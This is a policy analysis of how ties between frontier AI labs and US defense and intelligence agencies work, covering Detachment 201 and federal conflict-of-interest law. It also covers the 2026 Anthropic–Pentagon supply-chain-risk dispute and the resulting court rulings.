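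Anthropic's publications show a change in what it discloses, without relying on anonymous sources. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two new attacks in some detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The NSA may have caused some of this change, but the later findings were also more dangerous because they involved cryptography that protects the internet, while the July attacks did not affect any system in use. Security researchers often withhold details of such flaws until people have had time to fix them, even when no intelligence agency asks them to.

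### Clearances as evidence of direction

If the NSA adopted the proposals, a lab cryptographer's clearance would be evidence that a security institution was directing research, because that institution would have decided who could study a subject and probably who could read the results. The clearance would not be evidence of military use, since the cryptographer might never work with a military customer and the armed forces might not use the lab's models at all.

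Anthropic might soon need clearances for its cryptographers, even though the Pentagon has moved most of its classified work off Claude. If so, a rise in the company's cleared staff would not be a sign of growing military use. OpenAI's clearances would be harder to interpret, because it might have both cleared engineers who serve the Pentagon and cleared cryptographers who work under the NSA's restrictions. OpenAI's February agreement does not cover the NSA, so the agency can influence the company's research without being a customer under that agreement.

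The order of events also differs from the usual worry about former officials, in which a person joins a lab and then steers it toward a security agency's wishes. Here the NSA approached the companies first, and the clearances would follow. They would result from the agency's influence, although they could also prolong it. A lab can resume research soon after a temporary pause ends, but a clearance requirement could affect its hiring for years.

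The requirement could make job advertisements weaker evidence of classified contracts. In 2025, an advertisement for a cryptographer with a Top Secret clearance would have suggested that a lab had or expected such a contract. Under the NSA's proposals, every American lab that studied the subject might have to post similar advertisements, even if it sold nothing to the military.

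## Detachment 201 and other schemes that put company staff in government

Officers of Detachment 201, the Army Reserve unit for technology executives, can work for the government and a lab at the same time, whereas former officials leave the government before they join a lab and engineers with clearances remain ordinary company employees. The unit is probably the most famous personnel tie in the field, but it is weaker evidence about frontier labs than its publicity suggests, because in June 2026 only one of its seven announced members, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, was known to work at one.

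### How the first four joined

The unit began with Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon's first chief talent management officer, who wanted senior technologists to be able to serve immediately while keeping their jobs. According to WIRED's *What Big Tech’s Band of Execs Will Do in the Army* (2025), he met Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, at a conference in early 2024, and they worked out a plan. Sankar then recruited Bosworth, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024. The Army swore in all four on June 13, 2025. It named the unit after 201, the code a web server returns when it has created something new.

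Parmeter told WIRED that a closed selection was appropriate for a pilot program with an unknown outcome. Task & Purpose's *The Army launched a website so tech bros can sign up* (2025) reports that the Army soon opened a website for other applicants, and that nearly 150 people sent résumés within weeks. But the first four commissions all came from one executive's plan and went to him and the people he asked to join him. McGrew had previously worked at Palantir. Counting the commissions as four separate signs that technology companies are moving toward the military therefore overstates the evidence.

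The commissions showed that executives no longer feared a backlash for joining the military. Weil told WIRED that ten years earlier the decision would probably have gotten him "canceled". Bosworth said Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, supported him, according to The Blaze. The companies' military deals were better evidence of their attitudes. Meta had just announced a partnership with Anduril to pursue military contracts, and OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award became public within days of the ceremony.

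### Rank, training, pay and hours

Most officers become lieutenant colonels in the second decade of their careers, and many then command between 300 and 1,000 soldiers. Most people who get direct commissions in the Army, such as doctors and lawyers, start as captains or majors, according to Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. Members of Detachment 201 started as lieutenant colonels, but they are advisers and are unlikely to command anyone. The rank is also less impressive inside the Pentagon, where it is often the minimum for getting into meetings, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Making them full colonels would have required Senate confirmation.

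The first cohort got about two weeks of training, partly online and partly at Fort Benning in Georgia, instead of the Army's six-week course for directly commissioned officers. The second cohort, which joined in June 2026, also trains partly online and partly in person. Army spokesman Orlandon Howard said its members must still meet all the requirements of the full course, including annual fitness tests and weapons qualification, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

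Military.com estimated the pay at $10,000 a year. Sankar, who sold about $368 million of Palantir stock in 2024, promised to donate his pay to a charity for soldiers. The pay is therefore unlikely to be anyone's reason for joining, and it gives the Army no financial leverage over the members.

Accounts of the executives' hours differ. In June 2025 an Army spokesman said they would serve one weekend a month and two full weeks a year, like other reservists, according to Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025). That is about 38 days. WIRED reported about 120 hours, some of them remote, and in 2026 the Army gave a minimum of 112, or 14 eight-hour days. The 2026 figure is probably the most reliable because the Army had by then run the unit for a year. If the first four officers each served 112 hours, they gave the Army 448 hours of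 advice that year, less than a quarter of one full-time job. They may have served more, and they have signed up for eight years.

### The members and their employers

On June 10, 2026, the Army commissioned three more lieutenant colonels: Dane Knecht, Sam Pullara and Serkan Piantino. The table lists the posts of all seven members, as given in the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) and earlier announcements.

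| Member | Joined | Post at commissioning | Latest published position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Same |
| Andrew Bosworth | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta | Same |
| Kevin Weil | June 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Announced his departure from OpenAI in April 2026 |
| Bob McGrew | June 2025 | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab | Same |
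| Dane Knecht | June 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | Same |
| Sam Pullara | June 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | Same |
| Serkan Piantino | June 2026 | None given; formerly at Facebook AI Research and Reddit | Same |

Only two of the first four members, Bosworth and Weil, worked at a frontier lab when they joined. Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company but is not usually counted as a frontier lab. Weil later moved from OpenAI's products to its science project, and then announced that he was leaving, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Nobody in the second cohort was working at a frontier lab when they joined. Knecht's company, Cloudflare, protects and speeds up websites, and Pullara's company invests in startups. Piantino helped found Facebook's AI research group, now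 part of Meta, but had since been an executive at Reddit.

Press summaries can hide this decline. They can accurately describe the unit as having two members "from OpenAI" and two "from Facebook", which makes it sound as if half the unit came from frontier labs. Only Bosworth's membership is evidence of a current tie.

The roster is also a poor guide to which companies supply AI to the military. MeriTalk reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. The Army's list of members a month later shows none of them as a current employer. Meta, the only frontier lab on that list, was not among the eight. OpenAI's staff ties to the unit ended just as its classified work was expanding. Anthropic was already selling Claude Gov when the unit began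 and has never had a member.

This comparison can miss some of a company's military business. Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) noted that Meta and Anduril were competing to supply the Army's next headset for soldiers. Bosworth's commission was consistent with Meta's interest in headsets. This is some evidence that Meta was moving toward military work, but hardly any evidence about its language models.

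### What the officers have worked on

The Army had not chosen any projects when it swore in the first four officers. According to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*, The Wall Street Journal reported that they might teach soldiers to use AI systems, use health data to improve fitness and advise on buying more commercial technology. Parmeter gave WIRED a more strategic example, in which the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific asked how advances in machine learning would affect security there over the next five to 10 years.

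The work that the Army has since described is more mundane. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, and its press release described contributions in four main areas:

- **Munitions.** The officers helped identify critical supply chains so that the Army could shorten manufacturing times. They also advised on investment in its own arsenals and depots.
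- **Software developers.** They helped plan how to send developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which often tests new technology.
- **Autonomy.** They helped adapt ideas from self-driving cars to robots in the air and at sea, and contributed to strategies for autonomous systems and for defense against drones.
- **Talent management.** Sankar advised on how the Army recruits and uses skilled people.

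None of these descriptions mentions a language model or a product from a frontier lab. The U.S. Army Reserve did describe McGrew as an expert in large language models in a photo caption from the 2025 ceremony. In 2026 Howard listed AI and machine learning among the unit's subjects and said that its members directly advised Army teams on technical changes to systems (Baker, 2026, *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*). McGrew may have given unpublicized advice on, for example, how well a model would summarize maintenance records, but the public record gives no sign that the unit brought a lab's model into the Army.

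Two of the topics were closely related to the members' own businesses. Palantir sells software for analyzing the kind of data a munitions supply chain produces. OpenAI was working with Anduril on air defense in 2025, so it may have had an interest in the Army's plans for stopping drones. The Army has not published a list of which officer worked on which topic, except that Sankar advised on talent. A full list would show whether the Army kept each executive away from work that could benefit his company.

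It is also hard to tell how much the advice mattered. The Army wrote that the officers' work "influenced" its initiatives but gave no examples of decisions that would have gone differently without them. The four officers could have had some good ideas in 448 hours, but they probably did not design a munitions strategy.

### The law on conflicts of interest

Section 202 of title 18 of the US Code creates a category of "special government employee" for people who perform temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365. They face looser rules than regular officials on some subjects, including outside pay. Reserve officers belong to this category while on active duty solely for training. Those who volunteer for more than 130 days of extended active duty count as regular officers, but those called up involuntarily remain in the special category. The section doesn't specifically mention reservists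 who volunteer for a few days of advisory work, but they seem to fit its general definition.

According to the Office of Government Ethics' summary of *United States v. Baird* (1994), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a reservist who had served beyond the 130-day limit was a regular officer unless a statutory exception applied. He was therefore subject to section 203, which makes it a crime for officials to accept pay for representing others in dealings with the government. The court also held that prosecutors did not have to prove specific intent to break the law. An executive who volunteered for a six-month tour could therefore face prosecution for continuing to do paid work on a company's bids to federal agencies. Members of Detachment 201 serve 14 days a year, so they are unlikely to reach the limit.

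Section 209 generally prohibits anyone except the government from paying a federal official for official work, but it exempts special government employees such as the Detachment 201 officers. Meta can therefore keep paying Bosworth without having to prove that none of the money rewards his Army service.

The most important rule for the unit, section 208 of the same title, applies to special government employees as well as regular ones. An official may not participate personally and substantially in a "particular matter", such as a contract, if they know they have a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count too. Participation includes giving advice or recommendations. An officer who recommends a product to a general may therefore break the law even if someone else signs the contract, so the Army's assurance that these officers do not make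 purchasing decisions is not enough to show that they comply.

Suppose the chief technology officer of Marram, an invented lab, joins Detachment 201. She may not advise a general on whether to renew the Army's contract with Marram. She should also not comment on a rival's bid for the same work, because Marram would gain if the rival lost. She can safely advise on how to recruit programmers. It is less clear whether she may advise on a question such as whether the Army should use language models to draft routine reports. Ethics rules generally do not treat broad policy that affects a large and varied group as a particular matter, so her lawyer might allow it. But another lawyer might decide that the question is too specific, because only a handful of companies make the best models.

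The official responsible for an appointment may grant a waiver by deciding in advance and in writing that a financial interest is too small to affect the person's service. That would be difficult to justify for Sankar or for Bosworth, who received Meta stock awards worth more than $75 million in 2024. The public can request copies of these waivers, although the agency may withhold some information. A waiver that let a lab executive advise on AI purchases would be much stronger evidence of a route into the military than the commission itself.

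### Recusal in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Military.com reported that the four executives would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon, and that there was "virtually no systemic oversight" of possible conflicts. A year later, Howard told DefenseScoop that members had to recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. He said the officers also had to file a standard confidential financial disclosure form, take ethics training every year, and get a legal review of each task, and that the law barred them from selecting vendors.

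These accounts may be about different jobs, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Military.com's report concerned the companies' business with the Pentagon, while Howard was describing the officers' work for the Army. An executive could leave every Army discussion that affected Meta and still help Meta plan its military sales. Section 208 also applied from the day the four took their oaths, so they were never allowed to advise the Army on their own companies' contracts.

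The Army's explanation improved over time. In 2025 its spokesmen promised "firewalls" and said that the usual rules for reservists would apply, without describing how these would work for a part-time officer with a fortune in one supplier's shares. By January 2026 Miller could give an example, saying that Sankar could not deal with AI programs in his reserve role. The best evidence that the process has some force comes from Task & Purpose, which reported that the three officers commissioned in June 2026 had no projects at first because lawyers were still reviewing their disclosures.

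Outsiders still cannot check whether the safeguards work because the disclosure forms are confidential and the Army has not published the legal reviews or a list of recusals. The safeguards also depend heavily on the officers recognizing when a casual conversation with a general has turned to something their company sells.

### The complaint to the inspector general

On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the first four appointments. According to MeriTalk, the group argued in its letter that the executives had a clear financial interest in the Pentagon's adoption of AI and might use their positions or nonpublic information to benefit their employers.

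No outcome appears to be public. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*, written after the second cohort joined, mentioned only the request for an investigation. The letter went to Steven Stebbins, but the office has since had a change of leadership. The Senate confirmed Platte Moring as inspector general in December 2025, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Official Biographies* (2026). An inspector general can decline a request or look into it without an announcement, so the lack of a published finding isn't evidence for or against wrongdoing by the officers.

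The complaint is a reasonable summary of the risk, but it isn't evidence that anyone abused a position. The group wrote it less than three weeks after the ceremony, before the Army had assigned any projects. The group also described the officers as overseeing the military's use of AI, which is much more power than they seem to have had.

### The dispute over the unit

Supporters argue that the Army needs expertise it cannot afford to hire full-time. Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides and found strong support for bringing civilian technologists into uniform. Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at a Washington think tank, said the United States would need more such people in a war in the Indo-Pacific, including logistics experts from companies like FedEx. The Army commissioned executives during both world wars. Its spokesman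 David Butler told Breaking Defense that it now wanted to do so before a war, to prepare and deter.

One objection is that the Army could get the same advice from civilians. Parmeter acknowledged to WIRED that the military already had a program for trusted civilian advisers who could work part-time. Supporters answer that the uniform changes how soldiers respond. Weil argued that having taken the same oath makes a difference on an exercise, and Miller told DefenseScoop that units treat people differently when they serve in uniform and can deploy. This is plausible for someone who spends weeks with a unit in the field, but less convincing for an adviser who works 14 days a year, partly from home.

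Critics also object to the executives' rank. A former Army lawyer, who entered by direct commission when doctors became captains, complained in the Miami Herald about executives becoming lieutenant colonels. The complaint has little bearing on militarization, though it may be a good argument about fairness to other officers. An officer's direct access to the Army's chief of staff would be more useful to a lab than a higher rank.

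The more serious worry is that members meet senior Army leaders, learn what frustrates them and may get to know the people who will run future programs. Sankar wrote in The Free Press that America had given his family a life and that technologists like him needed to give back. A congressional adviser told Military.com that it was worrying when "it isn't obvious what rich guys get out of something". An executive can join out of patriotism and still return to work with a better idea of what the Army wants to buy. According to The Blaze, The Wall Street Journal reported that members could not share information with their employers, but that rule cannot stop executives from considering a general's priorities when they plan products.

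Existing contracts are weaker evidence of improper influence than critics sometimes imply. Meta and OpenAI announced their deals within weeks of the ceremony, so they must have negotiated them before any of the four began serving. The deals and the commissions more likely both resulted from the companies' growing interest in military work and the Pentagon's growing interest in technology companies.

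WIRED raised a different concern, that officers who are supposed to make the Army more lethal will also set policy at companies that build very powerful AI. Parmeter replied that their wider perspective would be an advantage when their companies decided where to take AI. He meant to reassure, but he was describing something close to military direction of the companies. He also said that he had wanted an "Oppenheimer-like situation", referring to the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Weil insisted that his service was personal. There is no public example of a member changing a lab's research or products at the Army's request, and two weeks of advising on munitions would give the Army little opportunity to make such a request.

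### How recusal limits a member's usefulness to a lab

If the recusal rules work, they block the most direct way for members to promote military use of their companies' models. Bosworth cannot recommend Meta's models to a general, help write requirements that suit them or criticize a competitor's bid. He can advise only on subjects in which Meta has no stake, where his knowledge of its models is least relevant. His commission should therefore barely change an observer's estimate of whether the Army will use those models (a likelihood ratio close to 1), unless the observer has reason to think the safeguards are failing.

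The Army recruited these people for their knowledge of technology, but strict recusal keeps them away from many of the decisions where that knowledge would help most. Accounts of the unit's work may emphasize talent management and munitions partly because lawyers could easily approve work in those areas.

People who have left the labs may be freer to advise the Army. A former research chief with no remaining shares in a lab could help the Army choose among models without breaking section 208, as long as their new employer and investments had no stake in the choice. The members with the weakest current ties to frontier labs could therefore have the most say over how the Army uses frontier models. Leaving is not enough on its own, however. Weil's job at OpenAI came with stock options that could be worth several hundred million dollars if the company went public, according to Task & Purpose.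 If he kept them, he would still have to stay out of matters that affected OpenAI.

Recusal does much less to prevent the military from influencing the companies. Section 208 limits what officers do for the government, not what they do at their companies. Bosworth reports directly to Zuckerberg and can argue for a change to Meta's models without consulting an Army lawyer. If his service made him more sympathetic to military needs, Meta's work could shift even if he followed every ethics rule. His commission is therefore slightly better evidence of possible direction than of military use, but an observer would still need to see a change at Meta that his ordinary commercial reasons could not explain.

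### The Navy Innovation Unit

In June 2026, the Navy announced its own search for technology experts (Jamison, 2026, *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts*). Its Navy Innovation Unit, part of the Navy Reserve, is looking for people who build technology more than for famous executives. Candidates should have worked at young startups or delivered successful products at scale, and the Navy also considers their patents, academic papers and contributions to open-source software.

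By November the unit was taking shape, according to *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026). Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy for personnel, said it would combine 15 existing reservists who worked at leading Silicon Valley organizations with 10 newcomers from the private sector. The Navy received about 300 applications for those 10 places. It is making the newcomers lieutenant commanders or commanders, and a commander is equivalent to a lieutenant colonel in the Army.

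Members will keep their private careers, and the same federal law on conflicts of interest applies to Navy and Army reservists. But a recruit who works on software will find it harder to avoid matters that affect an employer's interests than one who advises on recruitment. Kohlmann said the newcomers would get a chance to "go run wild within our systems", which may give the Navy's lawyers many possible conflicts to review.

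Harper does not name the members or their employers, so the unit cannot yet count as a tie to any particular lab. But some technology workers, such as the 15 existing reservists, already serve part-time without attracting attention. Parmeter told WIRED the same about reservists in the industry, who he claimed include generals at Google. A lab engineer who has spent a decade in the Navy Reserve has a personnel tie just as Bosworth does. Such ties probably existed when labs still refused military work, so they are poor evidence that anything has changed.

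### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force brings company staff into government full-time. The Trump administration launched it in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 engineers and other specialists for two-year terms, according to Security Careers Help (2025). Most are early in their careers. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* describes a smaller group of more than 100 managers from over 20 partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. These managers, who matter most for ties to labs, can take a leave of absence from their companies and return afterward.

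Their pay raised a legal problem that Detachment 201 avoids. Technology companies often promise employees stock that vests only after they have stayed for a certain time, and people who resign usually lose whatever has not yet vested. Managers on leave want to keep this stock, but someone who works full-time for the government for more than 130 days is normally a regular employee, and the law bans regular employees from taking outside pay for government work. In 2026 a Justice Department opinion let Tech Force recruits keep their unvested stock. The Office of Personnel Management, the civilian agency that runs the program, plans to use the same flexibility for other schemes.

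The opinion makes it easier to recruit experienced people, who might otherwise have to give up a large part of their wealth. It also leaves them with a strong interest in their company's success and a job waiting there. Speaking to Nextgov/FCW, ethics lawyers asked whether such employees would be more loyal to the government or to the company. The opinion only briefly discusses section 208, which still bars the managers from official matters that affect their employers. This could be awkward if an agency wanted an OpenAI manager to run its AI projects, since OpenAI would be a likely supplier.

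Being listed as a partner company does not establish a personnel tie to a national security institution. Nextgov/FCW does not report how many managers OpenAI or xAI will send, or to which agencies. An OpenAI manager who modernized software at the tax agency would have no such tie. One who spent two years at the Pentagon choosing which tasks to give to AI would have a much closer tie than an officer who advises the Army for 14 days a year.

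## OpenAI and Anthropic in the 2026 Pentagon dispute

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, and the Trump administration moved to cut off Anthropic. Both companies employed people with national security backgrounds, and both had won Pentagon awards with the same maximum value the previous summer. If personnel ties decided which labs got military business, the two companies should have fared about equally well.

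### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon gave OpenAI a prototype award with a $200 million ceiling in June 2025, and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI awards with the same ceiling in July. A prototype award pays a company to try out a technology for the military before the Pentagon decides whether to buy it on a large scale. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so equal ceilings don't mean that the companies did equal work.

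Of the four, OpenAI had the most prominent ties at that date. A former head of the NSA sat on its board, Katrina Mulligan was negotiating its national security agreements, and Kevin Weil had just become an Army Reserve officer. Anthropic had recently added Richard Fontaine to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's national security advisory council did not exist until August, and James Baker arrived in 2026, so neither helped the company win the award.

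Much less was public about former officials at Google and xAI. But xAI's owner, Elon Musk, also ran SpaceX, a major military contractor, and had led the administration's cost-cutting drive in early 2025. These ties probably gave xAI better access to senior officials than any retired general could have, but they would not show up in a count of former Pentagon staff at xAI.

All four companies got the same result, so the awards can't show whether ties matter. Anthropic's best-known ties also can't explain its head start on classified networks. In its response to the threatened designation, Anthropic said it had worked on those networks since June 2024 and was the first frontier lab to deploy models there. Fontaine joined the trust a year after that date.

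### How the talks failed

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The company objected to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that better models would not resolve.

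The main events, most of which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) took from the later court opinion, were these:

- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.
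- On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. They had six months to remove it from systems that already relied on it, according to Security Boulevard (2026).
- On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic received the notice the next day.
- On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
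- On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

The government had never before applied this designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the designation applied only when customers used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On that reading, an aircraft maker could not use Claude to write software for a bomber but could use it to plan an office move.

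The Pentagon had a serious argument that the military should be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not decide which operations are acceptable. It also had practical grounds for concern, since a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work. The D.C. Circuit accepted those grounds. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way.

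These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but it is less obvious that they make a company a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law defines that as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use or spy through it. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and written them into its contract.

The dispute is also evidence that the pressure came from the Pentagon, which wanted Anthropic to drop contractual limits and was willing to do it considerable harm when it refused. Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab with a large military business and several former national security officials on its payroll could still resist. A smaller company that depended on the contract might have given in, and outsiders might never have heard about it.

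### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI accepted a phrase that Anthropic had rejected, allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", subject to further conditions. Under the contract, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends on those rules, which a later administration could loosen. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not weaken the limit. OpenAI also runs the models only in its own cloud deployment, which it considers unsuitable for powering fully autonomous weapons.

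The company tightened the surveillance terms within days, adding language on March 2 that bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This was an important gap to close, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does little if the government can lawfully buy records of where people have been.

OpenAI maintained that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. It wanted to calm relations between the labs and the Pentagon. Critics could reasonably reply that OpenAI still weakened Anthropic's bargaining position by signing when it did.

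Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses even if they were legal. OpenAI relied on current law, its own technical controls and its right to end the contract. The difference between these positions will seem larger to someone who distrusts the government's reading of the law than to someone who thinks the law already forbids mass surveillance. It still explains why the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and not Anthropic much better than the two lists of former officials do. Joseph Larson, who led OpenAI's work on the deal, probably could not have secured it if OpenAI had insisted on Anthropic's terms.

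xAI agreed to supply Grok for classified systems earlier the same week. By September, military users had both Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing intelligence and other battlefield data, according to Vincent. Google started on the unclassified GenAI.mil site and was among the classified suppliers that the department announced in May 2026.

The Pentagon also told OpenAI that it would set up a working group of lab leaders, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff. Regular meetings could give the Pentagon more influence over the labs' plans than a former official on a lab's payroll would, but they could equally give the labs more influence over the Pentagon's rules.

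### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned in early March over the agreement. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got.

People who resign on principle give up a salary and often stock, so a resignation is harder to dismiss as public relations than the appointment of a retired admiral. But OpenAI had already announced the agreement when a senior hardware employee resigned, so her departure adds almost nothing to the evidence of military use. It is better evidence about how OpenAI made the decision. She thought the company had moved too fast, which is consistent with important surveillance language being added three days after the deal. Because she worked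 in hardware, she may not have known what the contract's unpublished clauses contained.

Resignations are a poor basis for comparing labs. Staff who object to military work may never join a company that does a lot of it, and others may stay because they hope to change its policy. People also leave for other reasons. Weil announced the following month that he was leaving OpenAI, but he had chosen to become an Army officer, so his departure was unlikely to be a protest against military work.

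Collective protest has sometimes had more effect. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon program that grew into today's Maven system, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google objected without leaving by filing a brief, in their personal capacities, in support of Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement, and Google was on the Pentagon's list of classified suppliers in May.

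### Emil Michael's part in the talks

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He had worked there earlier as an assistant to the defense secretary, and was later Uber's chief business officer until 2017. He returned to the Pentagon in 2025 as a political appointee.

Michael's emails with Amodei became public at the end of June 2026 through one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) reported in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* that talks had begun in late 2025 and then stalled, partly because Amodei was ill in December. On January 14, Michael wrote to him to check in after the holidays. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that the two men argued over guardrails, not over whether the Pentagon could have Claude at all.

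When the talks failed, Michael also wrote the memorandum from which the department largely drew its stated case against the company. He then became the main public judge of the replacements, though he had an obvious interest in presenting the switch as a success. In September he told reporters that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either.

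Michael's stronger, more general argument was that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because the lead can change every month or even every week. A department that wanted several suppliers would have signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI even if none of them employed former officials.

Michael's old job at Uber is not a tie between a frontier lab and a security institution, because Uber is not a frontier lab, though critics of the revolving door might still see his career as an example of business influence over the military. The job gives no reason to expect that he would favor OpenAI over Anthropic, but investments could. Senate-confirmed officials have to file public financial disclosures, so outsiders can check which companies they held shares in when they took office, which they can't do for the officers of Detachment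 201. Michael's years in business may have affected how he bargained, but Hegseth had set the main demand in his January directive, and another negotiator would have had to press for it too.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Reddy and Talati, 2026) explains that the company challenged a designation under a military procurement statute in the Northern District of California and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit.

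On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, finding that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper hearing first. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, a point that *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats as central to the ruling.

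Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing authorized work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its support for AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

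On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December, Anthropic had won against one designation and lost against the other, though the loss was still open to review.

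The Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models by September without waiting for the courts, and in early October the BBC reported that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등*. The department had aimed to finish the switch by the end of August but ran late because so many of its systems contained Claude. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the Pentagon does not have to buy from it again.

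### The NSA and Mythos

Axios reported on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the designation was less than two months old. The report relied on two anonymous sources, so Security Boulevard's headline overstated the evidence when it described the use as confirmed by the NSA. Mythos Preview is unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic had limited it to about 40 organizations because of the damage attackers could do with it. The NSA therefore had special access, but so did companies trying to fix their own software.

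Reports of the agency's access over the next few months went back and forth:

- In April the White House and Anthropic were discussing wider federal use of the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The White House budget office planned protections that would let agencies use it, as Security Magazine reported.
- In early June Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Other agencies wanted Mythos but were still waiting for guidance from the White House, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*.
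- Later in June parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.
- On July 1 the Commerce Department was about to lift export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, which would let their users return, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.
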